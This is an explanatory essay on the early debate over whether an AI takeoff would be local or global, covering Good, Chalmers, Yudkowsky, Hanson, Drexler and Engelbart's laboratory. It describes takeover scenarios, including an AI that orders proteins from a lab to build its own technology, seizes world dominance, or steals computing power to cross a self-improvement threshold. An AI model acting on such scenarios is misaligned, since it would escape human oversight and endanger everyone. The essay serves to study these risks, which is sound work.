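# One AI System or a Broad Economy of Them: The Early Debate and What Has Happened Since

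## What the two sides disagreed about

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. From 2008 to 2019, a small group of writers argued over where a takeoff would happen. Some expected a local takeoff, inside one project or system, which would leave the rest of the world behind. (A very fast local takeoff is called "foom".) Others expected a global takeoff, in which a whole economy of AI systems, firms and people would advance together, with none far ahead of the rest.

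The best-known exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, according to LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the local view, and the economist Robin Hanson argued for the global one. Others joined later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a leading project could turn the world into a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing on nanotechnology, proposed that general intelligence would arrive as a growing set of services. Both camps drew on older ideas, including one that Drexler had helped to develop three decades earlier.

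### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good guessed that the first such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would be designing them.

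The philosopher David Chalmers later broke this argument into explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, listed three:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise depends on there being no war, loss of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle. "Soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

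Good's reasoning depends on its third premise. If a machine smarter than its maker by some margin can build a successor smarter than itself by the same margin, the successor can do likewise, and the chain continues. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false if intelligence has a ceiling, if smarter systems are not much better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. That series would not produce an explosion, because even if it continued forever, the machines would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the first one's maker.

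Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) expressed the same issue as a single number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. For AI, k stands loosely for how much further improvement comes from reinvesting one unit of improvement. If k is below 1, each round yields less than the last and the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called "combustion", exponential growth like that of the world economy. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair description.

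The machine that starts the process may not need to be nearly as capable as the one Good described. Yudkowsky called Good's condition sufficient but far more than necessary, and guessed that the threshold lay well below the ability of a very fast, parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. Chalmers showed that the argument works without general intelligence, as long as there is one skill that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that skill and the abilities people care about.

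Many critics have doubted that general intelligence is a coherent idea, or that machines will reach the human level soon. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants both points for the sake of argument and instead attacks the growth assumption, on the ground that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the standard example, computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its regular doubling of hardware capacity only by adding far more people and money. Thorstad considers that unsustainable. The example does not quite settle the matter, because an AI that does research adds to the supply of researchers, and the dispute is over whether that supply can grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The objection also applies to both camps, since a worldwide economy of AIs needs good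 returns on research just as a single project does.

Good's premises do not specify how many machines take part. Yudkowsky's own statement of the problem covers both one AI improving itself and a global population of AIs doing so. An intelligence explosion, meaning growth in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, can therefore be local or global.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, after which existing models of the world would stop working. Besides a superhuman computer, the paper listed biological enhancement of the brain, a close coupling of people with machines, and a large computer network that might "wake up" together with its users. Vinge thought the Internet, used as a joint human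 and machine tool, was progressing fastest and might get there first. Vinge also quoted a condition that later quotations of Good often drop, that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make *if* it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not believe it would be, and wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits.

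### Intelligence in a market of programs

The other tradition began with the practical problem of coordinating programs too large and varied for any one person to plan. In 1988 Mark S. Miller, then at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, and Drexler, then at MIT, published a set of papers on this problem. One of these, *Markets and Computation*, proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek *agora*, or marketplace. In these systems, programs buy computing resources and services from one another, and none can read or tamper with another's contents without consent.

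Suppose an engineer wants to check the design of a bridge. The engineer's program hires a second program to model the stresses. The second program rents processor time from the computer's owner, adds a royalty for its author and charges the first program for both. No central scheduler has to know what the whole system is doing. Each program produces something only if it sells for more than its inputs cost, and prices reflect what everyone else wants. Haggling takes time and money, which is why human economies contain firms, and Miller and Drexler expected software to form similar "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

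They also claimed that such a system would itself be intelligent. They argued that human society as a whole is arguably the most intelligent system now known. No individual could match what the computer industry does, yet the industry is a small part of society. If intelligence means the range of goals a system can achieve for whoever sets them, and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them, then a market can be very intelligent without having a self, a will or any goals of its own. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), a companion paper, describes a thought experiment in which problems are passed into a box through a window, with rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish solves very few, a box with a clever person in it solves many more, and a box containing an industrial civilisation solves vastly more still.

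The companion paper also describes software improving software, much as in Good's argument, but through trade among many owners rather than within a single program. In a software market, a successful program could use its earnings to buy more processing power and copy itself with small variations, which a business idea in a human market cannot do because the money it earns goes to the people who hold it. Programs that write better programs would collect royalties on what they had created.

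In 1988, Miller and Drexler acknowledged that nobody had yet built an agoric system. They attributed this partly to scale, since in small systems the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the savings. They also conceded that the analogy with human markets was not enough on its own to support their argument, because human markets are made up of intelligent people and it was unclear how well simple programs would do in their place.

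### Four questions in one

By 2008, two views of how AI would develop were familiar. In one, a single general machine rapidly overtakes everyone and takes control. In the other, many specialised systems with many owners improve together. Each view combines answers to four questions.

The two sides disagreed about how fast a takeoff would be. Thorstad reports that Bostrom counted minutes, hours or days as fast and months or years as moderate. The speed depends on how much the AI improves in each round and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission in the pile caused an average of 1.0006 more, and output doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons that sustained the reaction were released late. Without that delay, the same multiplication rate would have doubled output every tenth of a second. Similarly,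 for the same gain per round, an AI that improves by rewriting its own code would take off faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

The two sides disagreed about how local AI progress would be, that is, whether one system would pull ahead or many would advance together. The answer depends largely on whether improvements in one system spread to others. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept increasing their lead over chimpanzees because useful human genes never spread to the chimpanzee population.

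Whether the capability sits in one general system or many specialised ones is a separate question from who controls it. The two are easy to confuse because many separate programs suggest many separate owners. But *Markets and Computation* allows for a case in which one user owns all the machines and programs, and the money circulates within the system. Conversely, Yudkowsky wrote of a self-improving "agency" rather than an "agent" to include well-coordinated groups.

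How fast AI improves, how many firms share in the gains, and whether anyone builds a general system are separate questions, as two hypothetical cases show. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in six months, but every developer's methods reached its rivals within days and a hundred firms advanced together, the takeoff would be fast and global. If the same progress took twenty years, but one firm held the only workable design and everyone else rented from it, the takeoff would be slow and local. That firm might sell ten thousand narrow services and never build a general system, so it alone would control capability spread across many services.

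A global takeoff need not be slow, although the two ideas are usually paired. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson predicted that the world economy would double in between a month and a year, compared with about two decades now. A global takeoff also need not include everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could trade improvements with each other while human brains, which cannot install them, fell behind like a poor country that no one can invest in.

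However, the four answers are not fully independent. Yudkowsky gave the example of a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up would almost certainly not find it in time, so one project would win no matter how many rivals it had or how freely they had shared their work until then. Yudkowsky himself thought this case too extreme, but a lead also matters more in any faster takeoff. A one-week lead could be decisive in a takeoff that lasts a day, but is trivial in one that lasts ten years.

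### What each side expected to see first

A dispute about superintelligence is hard to test before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky made this one somewhat easier to test by contrasting an extremely local takeoff with an extremely global one. Several of the differences he described are observable well in advance.

| What to look at | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
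| Number of leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Research results | Leaders keep most of them secret | Developers publish or sell nearly all of them |
| Sharing between AIs | Rare, because designs differ too much; relearning from data is cheaper | Routine, because designs have become similar |
| Main source of a system's improvement | Its own modifications to itself | The rest of the AI economy and published research |
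| Very large systems | Stay unified and pursue coherent goals | Split into parts with their own local goals |
| Leads | A small lead grows into a gulf near the end | Leads stay small and laggards catch up |

Yudkowsky wrote both columns, so the right-hand one is an opponent's summary of Hanson's view, though it draws on Hanson's writing. Yudkowsky also warned that reality might match the left-hand column on some rows and the right-hand column on others.

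Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario, mainly because he expected very large returns on reinvestment and less because AI designs of the time were so incompatible. Chess programs had improved faster once their programmers began to share code openly, and Yudkowsky granted that this, together with Hanson's argument about compatibility, had made the global scenario "not completely unthinkable".

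The market tradition yields more specific expectations. If Miller and Drexler were right, programs should start paying each other per use for services well before any one of them is superhuman. Miller and Drexler also foresaw programs that buy their own hardware, lease room for it and hire people for jobs that need human knowledge. On the combustion view, economic growth should rise gradually as AI labour gets cheaper and takes over a larger share of the work. The early symptoms Vinge expected were that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and new ideas would spread ever faster. Both would happen on the way to either kind of takeoff, so they can't show which side is right.

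The last row of the table is the hardest to use. The global side predicts a close race among developers, but such a race is only weak evidence against the local side. In the local story the decisive gap opens late, so rivals could be a week apart until shortly before the end. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about the absence of a foom. Researchers keep building systems more capable than any before, and none has yet foomed, so the chance that the next one will is well under half. The chance that one of them will in the coming decades is much higher, and a few years without a foom do little to lower it. A firm's steadily growing lead over several years would be more informative, since the global side has no ready explanation for that.

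## Could one team's self-improving tools outrun the world? The 2008 argument over Engelbart's laboratory

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts the two exchanged in late 2008. Hanson's first post asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing an odd business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. Tool A is useful for building a better B, B for a better C, and C for a better A. UberTool wants millions of dollars to run this loop as fast as possible. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, it plans to more or less "take over the world".

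With a prize that large, even a tiny chance of success would make the company worth backing. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools improve other tools all the time, and occasionally a set of them improves together unusually fast, but such bursts usually end soon. Hanson counted at most three in human history that were strong and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool stood in for the AI project in the local story. If the plan sounds implausible for a team of people with excellent tools, Hanson asked, why should it sound plausible for a small team of AIs, or for a single AI?

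### The laboratory that had the tools

Hanson thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the laboratory of the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. His 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team gave a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a demonstration that included the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing.

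Hanson thought Engelbart's laboratory had nearly ideal conditions for a runaway loop, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century soon after it appeared, knew in some detail what the best tools would look like, and for years led a skilled team whose plan was to use tools to make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

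Hanson doubted that a few missing ideas were to blame, and thought that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference. In his view, most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them. A company that keeps its tools to itself therefore misses most of the insights that would make them good.

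Engelbart's laboratory showed its inventions to the rest of the field, which went on to use them, so it is not a clean test of UberTool, which would have kept its tools to itself. The case better supports the narrower claim that a loop of tools improving tools can be weak inside one team, even when its members understand exactly what they are trying to do.

### Earlier growth spurts and who won them

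Hanson based his wider case on the history of growth. He argued that growth stays steady for long stretches and rarely, with little warning, switches to a much faster rate. He named perhaps four such switches: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that each of the last three had made growth at least a hundred times faster.

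The world economy was doubling about every sixteen years at the time. Another jump of a hundredfold would cut that to about two months, and a thousandfold jump to about six days. Hanson projected a doubling time of a week to a month, following a transition of a few years at most. (The slower range mentioned earlier, which Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, came from an older paper.) But Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

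So Hanson also expected explosive growth, but he doubted that the first mover would capture most of it, and he cited the earlier transitions as evidence.

| Transition | How far the first movers got, by Hanson's account |
|---|---|
| Humans | They displaced their rivals, who had little way to trade with them or copy them |
| Farming | About half of the spread came from the first farmers taking territory, and half from neighbours who copied them and interbred with them |
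| Industry | Edinburgh gained some advantage and northern Europe gained more, but both needed a larger economy around them, and others could copy |

Hanson attributed the smaller leads of farming and industry mainly to information leaking much more easily, partly because people shared more standards. He also listed what decides how far a winner pulls ahead in any contest, using the example of firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The lead grows if the firms start with unequal resources, if earlier wins help a firm win again, or if the prize is worth much more than the resources needed to seize and defend it. It also grows if the firms work for a long time before anyone compares their products, if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if laws stop them from sharing designs. The lead shrinks if firms need inputs from each other, if information leaks, if they share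 standards that make the leaks usable, if antitrust rules limit winners, or if each firm can find its own niche. With more competitors, the best firm beats the runner-up by less but the average by more.

Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several, including how differently the competitors are built and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for the competitor or changes it. He thought recursivity, together with the advantage of earlier wins, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure what recursivity meant and did not see why AIs would gain more from past wins than human teams with tools do.

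Three transitions are few to base a trend on, and the trend helps only if AI resembles the more recent ones. In 2011 Yudkowsky asked whether the next big change would look more like the Industrial Revolution or more like the rise of human intelligence. If it looks more like the rise of human intelligence, the relevant precedent is the first row of the table, where the first mover took nearly everything.

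### The part of the process that never changed

Yudkowsky also objected to extending the growth curve at all, arguing that a trend is a poor guide once its cause has changed. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip. Human engineers had kept it going for decades, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. He saw no reason to expect the same curve if minds a million times faster did the engineering.

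Yudkowsky wanted to track "optimisation power" rather than growth rates. He meant the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars has a great deal of optimisation power. Natural selection has some too, since it produces cats. Human thought has more, since a programmer can design in an afternoon the kind of complex machine that evolution would take millions of years to reach.

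Natural selection and the human brain both stayed almost the same while their products improved. Natural selection produced ever more elaborate animals, none of which redesigned it. People built sciences and cities with a brain that has the same basic parts as the brains of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called this unchanging part the "protected" level. Changes rarely reached it, though sex altered how selection works, and writing and science altered how people think. He held that everything went faster after these changes. Their effect on the brain itself, however, was shallow.

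An AI that could rewrite itself would have no protected level of this kind. Suppose its owner asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, which looks like an ordinary programming task. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and bring a better mind to the next task. In the human case, natural selection produced the brain, the brain developed methods such as science, those methods produced knowledge, and people used that knowledge to build a bridge. The finished bridge doesn't change anything at the start of that chain, whereas the AI's finished work can improve the AI itself.

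Hanson tried to test this against the record. If changes to the protected level matter most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them, but he found that the two matched poorly. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted the theory. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and their writing did little to improve farming, so farming more plausibly led to writing than the reverse. A scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places without setting off an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry had instead needed networks of specialists, which required an economy of a certain size and density.

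Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He cared about how quickly better designs replace worse ones, and population or output can be a bad measure of that. A new kind of wolf might burn 10% more energy and hunt 20% better, and the land would then support fewer wolves, although the design had improved. The wolf example is reasonable, but if the theory makes no clear prediction about when history sped up, history cannot be used as much evidence for it. Hanson made this objection too, and hoped that Yudkowsky had other data to connect his abstractions to.

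### Why Engelbart's loop was weak

Yudkowsky began his explanation of Engelbart's failure with a simpler example, an optimising compiler, which translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Because the compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own code. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and the extra speed gives it time to find a few more savings on the next pass. On Yudkowsky's simple assumptions, each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total gain rises from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

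EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got further. It used rules of thumb, some of which could modify other rules, including the rules for modifying rules. It designed fleets for a space war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. It too stopped making progress, although Lenat helped by pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thought it was more recursive than anything before it, but too unintelligent to keep finding improvements.

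Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the labour of writing is thinking of good sentences and good arguments, which the computer didn't make easier. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the labour by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% would be only 2%. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant figure was productivity at making still better tools, and that office work contributes little to that.

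The other weakness was that nearly all of the progress came from outside the laboratory. If a laboratory produces 1% of the technology it uses, making its own research 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. The outside world might have a thousand times as many brains. A team this small can give itself a slight private edge or sell its tools to everyone, but it will not outpace the rest of the world.

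This is close to Hanson's own explanation. He and Yudkowsky both thought that Engelbart's team depended on a much larger community, and that no clever arrangement of tools would have changed that. They disagreed about whether an AI would depend on the community in the same way. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could do the community's intellectual labour itself, because it would be a mind and could do more of that labour with each improvement. He remarked that if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, "we would have had a situation on our hands."

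### Just below one and just above it

Each improvement to the compiler triggers only a fifth as much further improvement, so its k is 0.2.

The Chicago pile shows how much can depend on a small change in k. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. During the experiment, as Yudkowsky recounts, the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. The radiation rose and then levelled off after each pull until the last, of twelve inches, when it kept rising.

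Suppose that a thousand improvements start such a process in an AI. If k is 0.9994, they trigger 999.4 more, and those trigger slightly fewer. If k is 1.0006, as in the pile, they trigger 1,000.6, and those trigger slightly more. After ten rounds, the two processes produce about 994 and 1,006 improvements per round, so an observer who saw only the early rounds would have trouble telling them apart. After ten thousand rounds, the first is down to two or three per round and the second is above 400,000.

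Yudkowsky acknowledged that software is less regular than uranium. A programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs new ideas, and k will change as the easy ones run out or a discovery opens up new ones. Resources can also change k. A larger pile has a higher k because a neutron passes more uranium on its way out. Similarly, an AI improving itself very slowly might cross the threshold if it rented or stole much more computing power.

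Yudkowsky's 2013 report also set out the argument that k would stay below 1. In many computer science problems, results grow only with the logarithm of the effort, so each equal step forward takes several times as much effort as the last. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of thought into improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, about 6.908 units. If it adds these to its original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, which is barely more, and a third attempt gives the same result to three decimal places.

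Yudkowsky's evidence against this was human evolution. If intelligence got steeply harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. The human brain is also only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. These gains came from blind search, so Yudkowsky thought an intelligent designer should do at least as well. Hanson wrote that he did not yet understand the argument. It relies on the large assumption that what was easy for evolution to improve in brains will also be easy for an AI to improve in software.

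### From compound interest to an explosion

Yudkowsky used a bond to explain why a loop has to be both strong and lasting. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his total earnings still grow in a straight line, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If he reinvests the interest, what he earns depends on what he already has. Steady growth, y = m·t, then becomes dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is an exponential curve.

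He then applied the same change to a process that was already exponential. Chip engineers use computers, but the feedback is weak: Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, the doubling time of chips would go from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they design, the first doubling would still take eighteen months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work would take nine calendar months, and the doubling after that would take four and a half. On paper, infinitely many doublings fit into three years. In symbols, dy/dt = e^y, and y becomes infinite at a finite date.

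Yudkowsky called the example unrealistic. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, and the engineers become faster but never smarter, which leaves out the effect he considered most important. He used the example to show how a strong feedback loop changes a growth curve. He argued more broadly that a process that feeds back on itself this strongly should either fizzle out or explode. A smooth, gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

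Hanson was unpersuaded by the mathematics. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of factors develop together and many speed each other up, yet the total has usually grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. An equation can go to infinity if it includes only two factors that help each other, but the factors it omits, such as diminishing returns, still affect the real process. In the chip example, Yudkowsky had to assume that the sensors, robots and factories the imaginary engineers need would speed up along with them. Hanson also cited a chip expert, Jed Harris, who seemed to disagree that the latest computers mattered so little to chip design.

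The size of the claim also bothered Hanson. He estimated that an AI that went from unimportance to world domination in a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said this was not quite his claim. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing an AI to the critical point. From there it would need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more growth would follow. He said a foom that took two years instead of a week would also support his argument.

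Hanson's economic record is strong evidence about economies in which human brains do the research, but weaker evidence about the case in dispute, an economy in which they do not. Yudkowsky, however, had no measurement of k for any AI that could improve itself well, only an analogy with evolution and two programs that had fizzled. In his 2013 report, he conceded that nobody had yet modelled an intelligence explosion formally, and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns so that they could check them against history and rule some out. Later measurements of the returns to automated research would supply better evidence than either man had.

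In the meantime Yudkowsky did commit himself to some predictions. In December 2008 he listed three things that should not happen if his analysis was right:

- An AI improves itself from a low level up to that of a very smart human, and then gets stuck.
- Programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself up to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and its intelligence just keeps rising smoothly.
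- A large and varied population of specialised AIs becomes more competent than any person, although no single AI in it is, and the whole economy takes off together.

He allowed that programmers might push such an AI smoothly as far as average human ability. He thought this unlikely, and said it would count somewhat against him if it happened.

### A brain in a box in a basement

The two debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

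Yudkowsky called the scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed from someone else. A team much like the small AI projects of the day combines some deep insights of its own with published ones and builds, in its basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI reads what it needs on the internet, works out how proteins fold, and emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that will make the protein and mail it back within three days. The AI then uses the protein to start building its own technology.

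Hanson compared this to a James Bond villain whose private island is full of secret inventions, or to Captain Nemo, who develops submarines and undersea cities with a handful of followers. He said this makes good fiction, but real groups that cut themselves off do not out-invent everyone else. The box would start far behind a civilisation that had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, and would have to overtake all of it.

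Yudkowsky pointed out that a laptop ran at about two billion cycles per second and a neuron at about two hundred. If someone worked out how to run the brain's kind of thinking a million times faster, the machine would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that plenty of people have computers in their basements. A faster machine helps everyone who owns one, so the winning team would need something the other owners lacked. He added that computers had been around for decades without greatly changing the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, which no one would expect to take over the world.

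Yudkowsky then complained that Hanson was conflating two questions: whether a mind far better than the human brain is possible and within reach, and whether one group would get there alone. Hanson granted much of the first, accepting that a machine the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain, and that machines might make the world economy grow much faster. But he denied that one or two discoveries could get a single team there ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing, probably fewer than a hundred and certainly more than one. They next disputed how much such insights matter compared with a large stock of knowledge that AIs might share.

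Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their examples suggest. In 2008 Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%. In 2011 Hanson told the audience that the scenario was worth guarding against and that he was glad Yudkowsky was working on it.

The small team is the part of Yudkowsky's picture that has aged worst. AI development projects now cost billions of dollars, and none of the leading ones is small. But his underlying argument doesn't require a small team. In his 2013 version, the explosion starts with the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself, and that system could belong to a large company. If it has to wait for new chip factories before each round of improvement, however, it is in the same position as Engelbart's laboratory,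 because most of what it needs comes from the outside world.

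## Could AI systems share what they learn? The dispute over content and architecture, and how it was later scored

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. He thought the answer depended on the difference between a system's architecture and its content. Architecture is the few basic design choices that everything else depends on. Content is the system's many small pieces of knowledge and skill, most of which a builder can add or replace one at a time. In an encyclopedia, the articles are content, and the scheme for arranging and linking them is architecture.

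Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers with paying customers. The developers mostly follow the same architectural standards and share content. Their systems improve mainly by accumulating content, and the more they have, the faster they can add to it. The whole AI sector might then grow very quickly, but since every developer would draw on much the same content, it is hard to see how one could get far ahead of the others. If progress came from powerful design insights instead, a project that found a few of them first could use each one to help find the next.

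He then put numbers on the second case. If there are twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and giving the project just enough extra ability to find the next, the total gain is 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought this was still "nowhere near enough". It covers only a third of the sixty or so doublings in his estimate of a foom. A million would be enough for Yudkowsky, who expected an AI past the critical point to need two to six orders of magnitude.

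Hanson also doubted that insights came in such dense sequences. He saw AI research as endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas, in systems that were "starved for content" because academics had little incentive to collect it. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether some group will find them soon are different questions. The next day he wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk trying to work out the reasons for his beliefs about how much of AI is large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Neither had much evidence on this in 2008.

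### Toasters and apples

Yudkowsky had set out his case for locality a few days earlier, beginning with an argument against specialised AIs. A human skill, he wrote, is the final product of an "economy of mind", in which specialised parts of the brain pass information to one another along something like production lines. An AI that matched people at only one job would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A machine can beat people at chess by methods no person would use. But research in biology requires new hypotheses, abstract concepts and long-range planning, and Yudkowsky thought that anything able to do all that could learn many other jobs too.

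Yudkowsky next argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008 a programmer could not buy a standard database of learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. A chess programmer could get records of old games, but the new program still had to learn from them itself. Yudkowsky thought this difficulty would persist even between AIs with identical source code. If two such AIs see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, whatever they then build from those concepts is "written in a different language". They could match up their words for apple by looking at one together, but they would need a special language to share much more. Cheap computing made trade even less attractive, since an AI could relearn from the raw data.

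Improvements to an AI's own code would be similarly hard to share. An AI can change its own program far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI with a different design, so the gains, and any further gains from reinvesting them, tend to stay with the AI that made them. Yudkowsky accepted that some abstract insights might be worth selling. But the buyer would have to understand AI design to use them, and an AI that understands AI design can improve itself. A shared takeoff therefore requires many AIs to reach that level before any one of them has taken off alone.

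This argument is about trade between AIs. Human researchers already understand AI design, and they can transfer ideas from one system to another long before the systems can do so themselves.

In his post, Yudkowsky considered two paths possible besides a smooth climb to average human ability. In one, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a crude but fast mind that crosses the critical threshold and sets off an intelligence explosion. In the other, programmers who understand intelligence well build an AI that modifies itself very precisely but more slowly, because it has to verify each change. The paths he ruled out included a joint takeoff of many specialised AIs, which he thought was the scenario Hanson favoured.

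### Was the summary of Hanson fair?

Yudkowsky described that scenario in five parts and warned that he might be attacking a misrepresentation. Hanson answered in two posts, on 6 and 7 December.

| Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky summarised it | Hanson's replies |
|---|---|
| There are many specialised AIs, each at human level or better in its own fields. Together they may outdo any person, but none does so alone | Hanson cut this part when he quoted the summary, and did not take it up directly |
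| AIs trade knowledge and even skills widely | He agreed, and expected commercial developers to share through common standards, with leaks adding to the flow |
| The AIs, their owners and the economy around them improve together | He agreed that the whole AI sector might grow very quickly |
| The benefits reach existing people and firms through trade, though these may become a shrinking part of the economy | He expected property rights to protect people, because AIs would need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves |
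| Growth looks like compound interest with a much shorter doubling time | He agreed on the shape, and expected a transition of several years to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster |

The summary was fair on sharing and growth, but Hanson's replies do not imply a population of narrow AIs. The developers he imagined could just as well be selling general systems built to a common design. Yudkowsky also noted, correctly, that Hanson expected "ems", software copies of human brains made by scanning them, to come first.

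Hanson's main answer was that the variety Yudkowsky saw was a sign of an immature field. Almost every new technology first appears in a wide range of styles and then settles on one that later looks obvious. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail, for example. As people learn what works, popular designs become standards, competitors turn to smaller variations, and anyone who keeps to an odd standard ends up on the margins. Hanson wrote that visionaries at AI conferences naturally had incompatible plans, but that companies selling software try much harder to be compatible.

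### Cyc and the baby

Hanson cited Cyc, which Douglas Lenat had started after EURISKO, as an example of accumulated content. Cyc is a vast database of facts that people enter by hand in a logical form. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, someone links the entry for Bob to the entry for engineers with a relation meaning "works as". A separate program reasons from these facts in long chains. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this reasonable, and expected that if Lenat was even roughly right, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge.

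Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random string and see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check simple sets of axioms, but nothing would connect its strings to the real world.

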